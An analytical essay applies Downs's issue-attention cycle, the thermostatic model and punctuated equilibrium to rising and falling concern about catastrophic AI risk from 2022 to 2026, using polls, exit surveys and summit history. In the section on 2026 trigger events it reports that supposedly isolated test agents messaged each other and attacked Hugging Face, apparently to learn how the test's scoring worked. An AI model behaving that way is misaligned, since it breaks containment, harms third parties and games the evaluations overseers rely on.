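# Issue-attention cycles, thermostatic opinion and punctuated equilibrium as models of a revival of concern about AI risk

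## What rose and fell after 2023: attention, concern and policy on AI risk

The public has two kinds of worry about artificial intelligence (AI). One is that AI could cause a catastrophe, for example if someone used an advanced system to attack critical infrastructure or if people lost control of the systems, with human extinction as the worst case. The other is about more immediate harms, such as lost jobs, higher electricity bills and data centres built next to people's homes. "AI risk" usually refers to catastrophe. Politicians often mention both kinds of worry at once, but the two need not rise and fall together, and combining them causes much confusion about public opinion on AI.

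Catastrophic AI risk was a major topic for governments in 2023, a minor one by early 2025 and a major one again in 2026. Political scientists have studied sequences of this kind since the 1970s, mostly in fields such as pollution, crime and defence. Three of their models are relevant here: the issue-attention cycle, the thermostatic model of opinion, and punctuated equilibrium. To apply any of them, one has to specify what rose and fell, because "interest in AI risk" covers five quantities that can move in different directions.

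### Five quantities

| Quantity | What it is | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | How much time and space the media, the public or an institution gives an issue in a given period | Counts of news stories, web searches or congressional hearings |
| Concern | How worried people say they are about an issue when a survey asks them | A survey question about that issue alone |
| Salience | How much an issue weighs against other issues | The share of people who name it as the country's most important problem, or as a reason for their vote |
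| Relative preference | Whether people want more or less policy than they now have | A question on whether government does too little, too much or about the right amount |
| Policy | What institutions with authority have decided and put into force | Laws, executive orders, budgets |

A respondent can tell a pollster that AI worries her a great deal and be just as worried about six other things. Salience depends on how she ranks AI against those other issues, which is why it matters more to politicians than concern does and is harder to measure. Usage of the terms varies. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, treat the share of people naming an issue as the "most important problem" as a measure of attention, alongside press coverage and congressional hearings. It fits better under salience, since respondents have to pick one problem over the rest.

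Even that question mixes an issue's importance with the extent to which it is a problem, as Wlezien (2003) pointed out in *On the Salience of Political Issues*. He started from a standard model of voting, in which a voter judges a politician by the gap between what she wants (*S*) and what she gets (*Q*) on each issue, and weights each issue by its importance to her (*b*), with the weights adding up to 1. The gap is the extent to which the issue is a problem. In the simplest version, an "important problem" is the product of weight and gap, *b* × |*S* − *Q*|, and the most important problem is the issue with the largest product.

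Suppose a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.6 and AI a weight of 0.1, with a gap of 2 on the economy and 8 on AI. The economy scores 1.2 and AI 0.8, so she names the economy as the most important problem. If inflation eases and the economic gap shrinks to 1, the economy's score drops to 0.6 and she names AI, although neither AI nor her view of it has changed. An issue can also lose its place because another one rises. A writer at Good Authority, a political science website, notes that wildfires or a very hot summer can displace crime and health care in voters' minds while those problems stay the same. Asking people for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" does not help much. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that the two questions get strikingly similar answers.

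Relative preference differs from concern and salience because it depends on what government is already doing. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, wrote it as *R* = *P*\* − *P*, the policy people want minus the policy they have. A person can be very worried about AI and still think the present rules are sufficient. *R* can also rise if a government repeals a rule, even when nobody has grown more worried.

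In early 2025, US policy on AI loosened while the public grew warier of the technology. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI oversight soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, cite a survey in which Americans' excitement about AI fell by 5 percentage points between December 2024 and March 2025, while scepticism and a sense of being overwhelmed both grew. The survey covered AI in general, not catastrophe, and three months is a short span, so it does not prove that the repeal caused the change in mood.

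### From ChatGPT to the Paris summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking for a "pause" on giant AI experiments. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Fast Company's *Chuck Schumer's effort to 'get ahead of' AI* describes the immediate reply from ethicists at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who wanted attention on the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies rather than on imaginary digital minds. People worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms were therefore competing for the same attention from the first months.

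On 30 May 2023, hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dreksler and colleagues report that public concern was also growing, with the share of US adults more concerned than excited about AI rising from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023.

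Governments took up AI risk in 2023, though Congress produced more discussion than legislative text. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced a legislative effort in April, and a month later people involved in the discussions told Fast Company that his office had little beyond high-level ideas. On 13 September he asked a closed meeting, made up mostly of technology executives, whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. Everyone in the room raised a hand, according to Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*. President Biden issued his executive order on AI that autumn. On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, attended by representatives of 29 governments. The participating countries agreed to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern", and the meeting led to an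 international scientific report on those risks.

A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. By the third, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the focus had shifted to innovation, investment and practical use. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit, and it drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The scientific report initiated at the Bletchley summit came out twelve days before the meeting and was included under one agenda heading. US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. President Macron said Europe was too slow for investors and should simplify its rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Fifty-eight countries signed the closing statement. The United States and Britain refused, though not purely because they wanted looser rules.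 The British government complained that the text did too little on global governance and national security.

In 2024 and 2025, presidents, ministers, summit organisers and some executives changed their priorities, and the agenda changed with them. They argued that heavy rules could cede leadership to authoritarian rivals. A trade-group representative had already given this warning at the Senate hearings of September 2023, Just Security reported. By the Paris summit, people in power were giving that argument priority over the risk of catastrophe.

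Only repeated surveys can show whether ordinary people's concern fell in these years, and in April 2025 Dreksler and colleagues knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI. The Paris summit does not show that the public had stopped worrying, because it did not measure public concern.

Not every institution followed the White House. MeriTalk's *AI Civil Rights Act Returns as GOP Weighs Another Moratorium* reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in the summer of 2025 to strip a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that 38 states adopted about 100 AI-related laws in that year's sessions. Those laws cover many subjects, so their number doesn't measure policy on catastrophic risk, but it does show that state legislatures were still acting on AI. In July, about three weeks after the Senate vote, the Trump administration published "Winning the Race",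 a plan of more than 90 federal actions.

### Scattered warnings, then a surge

Warnings about catastrophe continued through 2025 without an obvious centre. On 22 September, at the UN General Assembly, the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced a call for international "red lines" on AI, backed by 200 prominent politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates. A week later two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill requiring developers of the most advanced systems to get federal approval before release, after testing that covered loss of control. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a hostile account from a libertarian magazine, took the bill as a sign that more Republicans were coming to accept Democratic warnings. But Hawley's public case for the bill was about jobs, so it counts as a sign of anger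 about work as well as attention to catastrophe.

In 2026 attention rose sharply. AI systems carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and in the autumn several AI executives said governments should help supervise development. In September six of them signed a voluntary accord with Trump on safety audits. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press article from early December, reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast" and that a group named Irreplaceable had just begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Bills and drafts, some bipartisan, were then circulating in Congress, but lawmakers had not agreed on what a final law should contain.

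The incoming Democratic majority had promised to make AI a priority. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator, wanted a select committee for it. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rejected that idea but told reporters he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV. Politicians were still raising the two worries together. In an interview with McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, Senator Bernie Sanders listed jobs, privacy, children's mental well-being and democracy as people's fears about AI. He also wanted a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. A count of AI stories would include that interview once, without showing which of these fears had led to its broadcast.

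### Revival or marginal persistence

Go back to the autumn of 2025, when none of this had happened. The renewed warnings allowed two readings.

On one reading, they were the start of a revival, meaning a lasting rise in attention and salience above the earlier floor that also reaches institutions able to act. The floor is the level to which attention falls between peaks, which for AI risk means its level in the quiet stretch between the end of 2023 and 2025. Attention has to stay above the floor after the event that raised it has left the news, and a year seems a fair minimum because one dramatic incident can hold attention for a season. Salience also has to rise, so that more people put AI risk ahead of other issues without being prompted. Finally, a body with authority has to take up the issue, for instance when a committee moves a bill or an agency gains powers and staff. An open letter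 does not meet that condition, however eminent the signatories. The accord of September 2026 is a borderline case because a president signed it but compliance is voluntary.

On the other reading, the warnings were marginal persistence, meaning steady concern voiced mainly by the same minority, without a lasting place on the political agenda. We would then expect the same names to recur from one appeal to the next, few people to mention AI risk unprompted, and bills to stall. A large majority may tell pollsters they are worried even if only a small group organises, donates and votes on the issue, so we can't tell from the level of concern in surveys which reading is right.

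The evidence from 2025 for a revival of concern was weaker than it looked. Hawley and Blumenthal were a striking pair of sponsors, but both had already urged colleagues in September 2023 not to repeat with AI the mistakes they had made with social media. The 99–1 vote was a formal Senate decision, but it was about who may regulate AI, and a senator could oppose the pause on state regulation for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. On this record, predicting that concern would persist at the margins was at least as reasonable as predicting a revival.

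A sudden peak that subsides within months would count as neither a revival nor persistence. If anger over jobs and data centres rose permanently while worry about catastrophe stayed the same, AI would have become a bigger political issue, but concern about AI risk would not have revived. As of December 2026, attention had clearly risen and Congress was becoming more active, but too little time had passed to tell whether the rise would last.

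### Three models and a risk that lies ahead

Downs's issue-attention cycle, from *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), explains why public attention to a problem rises suddenly and then fades even though the problem remains largely unsolved. The thermostatic model, which Wlezien tested on public spending, explains why public demand for more policy falls once government supplies more and rises once it cuts back. Punctuated equilibrium, which Baumgartner and colleagues review, explains how the same institutions can produce long periods of small adjustments and, rarely, a very large change.

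None of the three models was designed for a risk that lies mostly in the future. Downs's cycle begins with a bad condition that already exists and that a minority, usually under 15% of the population, suffers from. Lost jobs and higher electricity bills could fit that description, but human extinction does not, because nobody has suffered from it yet. A standard example of punctuated equilibrium is American crime policy in the late 1960s, when crime was rising and there was disorder in the cities. But Baumgartner and colleagues also discuss civilian nuclear power, whose opponents made gains partly by using images of danger.

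The thermostatic model comes closest to fitting AI risk, because one of its test cases was defence, which also guards against events that may never happen. Wlezien used Americans' net dislike of the Soviet Union as a proxy for the threat. He compared it with annual appropriations, from which the public could learn whether defence was getting more or less money, but AI policy has no similar single figure.

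## How the issue-attention cycle works and how it has fared in tests

Downs, an American economist, published his article in 1972, when pollution had recently become a national issue in the United States. He noticed that public alarm had grown much faster than pollution. He argued that attention to a domestic problem depends on the kind of problem and on how news media deal with their audience, and only loosely on how bad conditions are.

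### The five stages

In the pre-problem stage, the bad condition already exists and alarms a few experts or interest groups, but most people haven't noticed it. Downs thought that conditions were usually far worse at this stage than when the public became interested, and cited racism, poverty and malnutrition as examples. A dramatic series of events usually ends the stage, as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967 did for the problems of American cities. Downs wrote that the public could also discover a problem "for other reasons", but did not say what they were.

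The next stage is alarmed discovery and what Downs called euphoric enthusiasm. People are frightened by the problem but confident that the country can fix it soon. Downs attributed this confidence partly to American voters, who press their leaders to claim that every problem has a solution. He also attributed it to a national habit of treating obstacles as external to society and believing that enough effort will remove them without any basic change in how people live.

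This confidence fades as people learn that solving the problem would take a great deal of money and also sacrifices by large groups, because part of the harm comes from arrangements that benefit millions. Cars, for example, cause smog and traffic jams but also let people go where they like. Many well-off white families valued living apart from poor and Black people, and opening the suburbs to everyone would take that away. New technology sometimes removes a harm without taking away the benefit, and Americans at first assume it nearly always will.

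In Downs's account, people realise the cost of solving the problem and then "almost imperceptibly" begin to lose interest. Some get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. Most feel a mixture of these. Around the same time, the public is usually discovering another issue, and its novelty draws attention away from the old one. Downs did not say how much of the decline comes from these reactions and how much from the newer issue.

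The issue finally enters the post-problem stage, in which it gets less attention, with occasional returns of interest.

### Which problems go through the cycle

Downs thought that only some major problems follow this path, and that those problems share three features to some degree. First, a minority suffers from the problem far more than most people do, so daily life does not keep reminding the majority of it. Second, the arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority. In 1972, for example, the law kept fuel-tax revenue out of public transport, which suited car owners and the highway lobby but hurt poor people in cities. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. Riots held television viewers' attention while they were shown every night, but interest in their causes dropped sharply once the footage stopped.

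Downs argued that excitement matters because much of the public consumes news as entertainment. A report on poverty therefore competes for limited space and airtime with sport, comics and horoscopes as well as with other reports. Once editors sense that a problem is threatening many of their customers and boring even more, they look for another one. Public attention then declines faster, since people who no longer see the problem in the news have less reason to think about it.

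### What remains afterwards

Downs concluded that issues that have been through the cycle almost always get more attention, effort and concern on average than issues the public has yet to discover, though summaries of the cycle often stop at the decline. While interest is high, governments may create agencies, programmes and policies, and these almost always outlast the interest. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for the "War on Poverty", which was still running in 1972 although poverty was no longer a central public issue. An issue that has been through the cycle can also recapture attention from time to time, or part of it can become attached to another problem that later dominates the news.

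This makes it harder to use the model to tell a revival from concern that persists only among a minority. An issue in the post-problem stage may seem to interest only a minority for years and then come back, and Downs gave no rule for predicting when or whether it will.

Downs judged that the environment, his main example, was already well into the realisation of costs and beginning to lose public interest, but he expected the loss to be slow. Much pollution, especially smog, is visible and plainly threatening. It also threatens almost everyone, so a politician can attack it without dividing voters as an attack on poverty or racism would. The public could blame a few rich and powerful companies. Downs thought technology could solve much of the problem without a change in people's habits, and that firms could recover the cost through higher prices, which are politically easier than higher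 taxes. Spending on clean-up would create an industry with an interest in more of it. The word "environment" was also vague enough for many different causes to use.

So his own leading case only partly met his conditions, because pollution harmed more than a minority and smog was hard to ignore. His argument implies that issues that fit the conditions poorly should fade more slowly than issues that fit them well, and researchers could check this.

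### A test on federal agencies

Downs had relied on his impressions of public life, without counting anything. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle in the structure of the US federal government. They used the official Government Manual to collect 2,071 organisational changes made between 4 March 1933 and 1 July 1982. They coded each as an initiation (a new organisation), a succession (one organisation replaces another that had a similar task or clientele) or a termination (abolition without a replacement), and counted the changes by policy area and decade. They preferred this measure to budgets because creating or closing an agency takes an explicit decision, whereas spending can grow simply because more people qualify for a benefit.

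Almost every policy area had a peak decade, such as the 1930s for agriculture, the 1940s for defence, the 1960s for welfare and the 1970s for energy. The peak decade contained 67% of the changes in environmental organisations but only 29% of those in natural resources. The 29% figure is weak evidence of a cycle. Some decade must have the most changes even without a cycle, and the "1970s" in these data run to the middle of 1982 and make up about a quarter of the whole period, so an even spread would have given nearly the same result.

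Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with public salience, using 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked for the country's most important problem. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as salience in seven of twelve policy areas, a decade later in four, and earlier only in welfare. The pattern is less clear for the creation of new organisations, which peaked before salience in three areas. They saw limited support for the idea that government responds to public opinion, and warned that decades are a coarse unit. A burst of public interest in 1961 and a new agency in 1969 would count as simultaneous.

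Their most important result for Downs concerns the floor. They named defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport as areas with markedly more activity after the peak than before, and gave an average increase of 66%. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Their own counts put the peak for education in the 1970s, the last period they covered, which leaves no "after" to measure. The periods are also unequal, since the 1930s column covers less than seven years and the 1970s column twelve and a half. Dividing their counts by the number of years gives these rates for the areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s:

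| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak decade | Changes per year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transport | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity rose in three areas and fell in two. The increase in defence was probably due more to the Cold War than to any lingering effect of earlier attention. Based on these numbers, a lasting increase is common enough to take seriously, but Downs's "almost always" is too strong.

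After a wave of new organisations, officials spent much of their effort replacing them. In commerce, which included labour organisations, these successions made up 38% of all changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood gave several reasons: the original need may have passed, governments make mistakes when they build quickly, an expanding programme may need a different organisation, and new leaders have other priorities. So a high count of changes after the peak can include agencies that a hostile administration is merging or closing. An agency that survives on paper may also no longer do its job.

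They also found that Downs never made clear whether government acts before or after the public realises the cost. If it acts before, an organisation with a budget will exist by the time interest fades, and its staff and clients will defend it. If it waits, interest may be gone before any such organisation is set up. The higher floor therefore depends heavily on when government acts.

### A test on 25 years of newspaper coverage

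Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, studied 767 news and opinion articles about genetically modified crops in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, from the first mention in 1978 to the end of 2004. They scored each article for nine "frames", or storylines that suggest what an issue is about, such as market prospects, scientific uncertainty or political conflict. They also recorded what kind of journalist wrote it.

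Coverage reached a small peak of 31 articles in 1987, stayed below twenty a year for most of the 1990s and then rose to a much higher peak in 2000. Larry Bohlen, an environmental campaigner, was largely responsible for that year's trigger event. He suspected that StarLink, a type of corn that regulators had approved only for animals, was getting into human food. Backed by a coalition of interest groups, he sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found StarLink in them, and he took the result to a *Washington Post* reporter. Four days after the story ran, Kraft Foods recalled the shells nationwide. Other companies recalled millions of boxes of similar products, but federal policy hardly changed.

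Nisbet and Huge described the curve as a "classic Downsian pattern". As Downs predicted, coverage also remained higher after the peak than before the rise. Their counts work out at 11 articles a year in 1995–97 and about 52 a year in 2003–04, though two years after a peak is early to judge where coverage will settle. But Downs's explanation involves public alarm and euphoria, and polls from the time suggested that Americans' concern about modified crops remained minimal while newspaper coverage rose and fell. The study also did not measure whether anybody had come to see a solution as too costly, so it confirms the shape of the curve but does not establish its cause.

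Nisbet and Huge's study is more informative about why some peaks are low. In 2000 the two newspapers carried 155 articles on plant biotechnology, against 403 on nuclear energy and 774 on Elián González, a Cuban boy at the centre of a custody dispute. Nisbet and Huge attribute the low coverage of biotechnology to where officials made the decisions. In 1986 the Reagan administration had left the regulation of genetically modified crops to three existing agencies, where scientists and companies had good access and the argument was technical. As a result, science and business reporters covered the subject, mostly writing about regulations and markets. Political reporters are more numerous and get more space, but they wrote only 12% of the articles between 2000 and 2002.

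Stem cell research, by contrast, was the subject of nearly 500 articles in the same papers in 2001. Political and general reporters wrote a quarter of them, and the coverage focused far more on strategy and morality. The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only two issues, and political reporters may simply move to a story that is already big.

In *Anthony Downs, "Up and Down with Ecology"*, a review of the article's influence, Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) sort the research into studies of public, media and government attention. In their classification, the evidence from federal agencies tests government attention and the evidence from crop articles tests media attention. Neither measures the alarm, hope and boredom that are supposed to drive the cycle.

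The review also separates attention from opinion, much as salience differs from concern. Dunlap and Scarce (1991) reported in *Environmental problems and protection* that support for environmental protection had persisted and then risen substantially. This finding does not refute Downs's forecast, because support is a measure of opinion rather than attention.

### The objections, and what failure would look like

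The most common complaint is that anyone can assign the stages once the whole curve is visible. This is fair, because the article gives no threshold at which discovery ends or decline begins. Downs placed the environment in the cycle while events were still under way, so it is possible to forecast with the model. But he relied on judgement, and another observer could have chosen a different stage from the same evidence.

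A more serious problem is that the model doesn't specify how long each stage lasts. Downs wrote that the stages vary in length but almost always keep their order. Since he also allowed for later returns of interest, a defender of the model can explain nearly any result. If attention is still high after five years, the defender can say that the decline has yet to start, and if attention falls and then climbs again, the defender can call the rise one of these recurrences.

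Critics also say that Downs neglected the links between issues. Nisbet and Huge report that many researchers fault him for overlooking competition in particular. This is a little unfair, because he did say that new issues draw attention from old ones and that old issues attach themselves to new ones. But he didn't explain which issues win attention. Nisbet and Huge fill part of the gap with the work of the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, who argued that news media and political institutions can each handle only a limited number of problems at once, so one issue's rise usually pushes another out. StarLink reached the news during a very close presidential race, and the disputed vote count in Florida soon displaced it.

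The objection about organised advocates is half right. Downs mentioned interest groups in the stage before the public discovers a problem but gave them little role afterwards, and Bohlen's taco shells show that a campaigner can cause the triggering event. Campaigners seem to find it harder to prevent the later decline in concern. American climate groups had nearly $100 million by some estimates, yet the share of people worrying "a great deal" about global warming fell 13 points in three years, to 28% in March 2010, according to Guber and Bosso (2012), in *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment*.

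The issue-attention cycle can fail a test only if a researcher sets a baseline and a time limit beforehand. Suppose newspapers print 100 stories a month about an issue before its discovery and 1,000 at the peak, and the researcher allows three years for the decline. If the count is still near 900 after three years, without new disasters to sustain it, the predicted decline has not happened. If the count is back at 100, interest has declined, but the claim that it stays above its pre-discovery level is wrong for that issue. A count of about 300 would fit both predictions. The limit has to be set in advance because three years is the researcher's choice, and a defender of the cycle could later ask for five.

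Counting stories cannot test Downs's explanation that attention drops because people realise how hard and expensive a solution would be. Testing it would take surveys that repeatedly ask people how hard and expensive they expect a solution to be. If Downs is right, their answers should become more pessimistic before attention drops. If attention drops while most people still expect a cheap and early solution, then realising the cost did not cause the decline, and competition from other news or loss of novelty is enough to explain it. His conditions could also prove wrong. If problems that hurt nearly everyone lose attention as fast as problems that hurt a small minority, then the number of people who suffer does not affect how long the public stays interested.

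## Attention to AI risk from 2022 to 2026 set against the five stages

The evidence for testing Downs's model on AI risk is patchy. It consists of landmark news stories from 2022 and 2023, a count of articles from South Korea, Gallup's monthly question about the country's problems, and the polls of voters in November 2026. These sources differ on how big an issue AI has become, mostly because they measure different things. A fair test would start with a monthly count of news stories about AI catastrophe, beginning before ChatGPT, to measure how high attention rose in 2023 and how far it fell afterwards.

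### News coverage and web searches

American coverage of AI turned from curiosity to fear within about a year. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) begins in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Journalists covered the claim widely but mostly doubted it. After ChatGPT appeared that November, stories were at first about copyright and cheating by students. The turning point came in February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and the paper put parts of it on the front page. The open letters about catastrophe followed in the spring. By June, *Time* was promoting its AI cover story with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY".

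This chronology shows when the mainstream press began covering the possibility of AI catastrophe. Because it draws on striking examples, it can't show what share of AI stories were about catastrophe or how quickly that share fell.

The Korean figures come from *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025). Kim and Jung collected 56,468 news articles that mentioned "generative artificial intelligence" between early 2023 and mid-2024, roughly 3,000 a month, along with 68,393 public comments. They used a language model to help identify the main topics in each set, then compared them. Their study drew on the theory of the social amplification of risk, in which "stations" such as news organisations make a danger seem larger or smaller as they pass on information about it. Korean media clearly amplified the risks of generative AI, but the effect stayed largely within particular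 stations, and journalists and commenters saw the risks quite differently.

The Korean series ends too early to show a revival, many articles that mention generative AI have nothing to do with catastrophe, and people who comment on the news are not a cross-section of the public. Still, the gap between press and public resembles the one in the American debate on genetically modified crops. Kim and Jung expected public discussion to move away from ethics and regulation and towards the wider consequences of industrial change. Those consequences are closer than human extinction to what American voters were angry about in 2026.

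Web searches are a poor substitute for a count of articles. Google scales search interest so that the busiest period for a term equals 100, which shows when interest peaked but not how many people were searching. Most people who search for "AI" are probably looking for a chatbot. A phrase such as "AI extinction" is closer to the subject, but so few people search for it that one film or popular interview could produce a peak.

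### The country's most important problem

Gallup's monthly survey lets people name the most important problem in their own words, but its table has no row for AI. The nearest category is "Advancement of computers/technology", for which Gallup's *Most Important Problem* gives these percentages, shown here with four other categories:

| 2026 | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
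| Computers and technology | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Environment, pollution and climate | <0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unemployment and jobs | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of living and inflation | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Government and poor leadership | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 | 25 | 30 |

Gallup (2026) recorded the same pattern in winter, with 1% for technology in December 2025 and less than 0.5% in November, January and February. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people, so 1% is around ten of them. Because of rounding, a single extra answer can move the figure from "less than 0.5%" to "1%", so the apparent rise in August may not reflect any real change in opinion.

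Gallup's technology row may understate how much AI troubles people. Someone who has lost work to AI could well answer "unemployment", and someone angry about an electricity bill could answer "cost of living", both of which Gallup would count as economic problems. But this explanation works only for the immediate harms. If people named loss of control over AI as the country's main problem, their answers would most naturally be counted in the technology row, and almost nobody gives an answer counted there.

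### The trigger events of 2026

The first event was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

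The breach made news in July and again in late August, when OpenAI and METR published their findings. In September Senator Hawley opened an investigation, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). There is less evidence of a public reaction. Gallup (2026) interviewed people from July 1 to 19, ending a day before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. The August survey was the first that could have reflected that news, and 1% of respondents named technology, the same share as in April.

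Employees of AI companies followed with a letter. In early September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned before his equity vested and warned that AI could kill all humans, as NDTV reported. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Eleven days after the essay, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, and the voluntary accord with Trump followed within a week.

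The resignation and the essay came so close together that a monthly survey can't separate their effects. Gallup's September interviews probably took place in the first half of the month, as they did a year earlier, so they would have covered only the first days after the essay. Executives, a senator and the Security Council gave AI much more of their time within weeks, while the share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem stayed at 1%.

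### What voters said in November

Two months later AI looked like a much bigger issue. In NBC News's exit poll, 23% of voters said it was "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor. But reports disagree about what voters were rating. The item was "data centers" according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, "AI and data centers" according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, and "AI data centers" according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). These reports probably describe a single survey, since the polling firm SSRS conducted the exit polls for a group of major media organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026).

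The wording matters because a voter who fears extinction but doesn't object to data centers could call "AI and data centers" crucial and "data centers" irrelevant. On any of the three versions, a voter concerned only about her electricity bill could have given the same answer as one who feared for humanity.

AI and data centres also mattered to fewer voters than the cost of living or corruption did. Asianet Newsable reported that nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, against 56% for AI and data centres, so at least four in ten must have given that rating to both. In a separate survey, the AP Voter Poll, more than half of voters described corruption as crucial to their decision, according to Head Topics' *AP Voter Poll Links Trump Policies and Inflation to Republican Midterm Losses* (2026). That is more than twice the share who called AI or data centres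 crucial, although the two polls may have phrased their questions differently.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) overstated the exit poll in reporting that a majority of voters called data centres a "top issue", because voters could rate as many issues as they liked as major. AI places much lower when people have to rank issues. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that most voters in the AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 people, named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found just before the election that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. The Free Press Journal reported that Wisconsin voters in a Marquette poll strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the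 cost of living, immigration and the economy.

Political professionals had expected something similar. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey, only 6% of senior congressional staff included AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, against 93% for inflation and the cost of living. That 6% and the 56% in the exit poll could both be right, because an issue can be a major factor for most voters without being in many people's top three.

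About four in ten voters wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump, according to the AP Voter Poll. This is evidence against the view of an investment analyst who, according to the Free Press Journal, told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

Anger about data centres is connected to opinion about AI. CBS News found that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that those voters also opposed having a data centre in their community. But "harm" could mean many things. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, did not mention catastrophe when he explained the vote to Nazzaro and Frazin. He said data centres represent a fear of being replaced by AI, of losing a livelihood and of rising energy prices, and he added "corruption" by technology companies.

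### Which stage each year resembles

Downs's sequence can be laid over these years, but each placement needs some force.

| Period | Closest stage | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Pre-problem | Some experts were alarmed and most people hadn't noticed | Downs expected conditions to be at their worst in this stage, but AI systems became more capable afterwards |
| 2023 | Alarmed discovery and enthusiasm | Open letters, frightening covers, the Bletchley summit | A successful product set off the alarm, and much of the enthusiasm was for the product |
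| 2024 to the Paris summit | Realising the cost, then losing interest | Leaders argued that strict rules would lose investment and help rivals | Politicians and executives made this calculation, and the public may not have |
| The rest of 2025 | Post-problem | Scattered warnings, with the scientific report from Bletchley still in being | State legislatures were busier with AI than ever |
| 2026 | A return of interest, or a second discovery | Dramatic incidents, then action by people in power | Downs gave no way to choose between the two |

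The model fits 2023 least well on euphoria, the confidence that a solution is near. The executives in Schumer's meeting agreed that government had a role, but that is a much weaker belief than expecting it to succeed soon.

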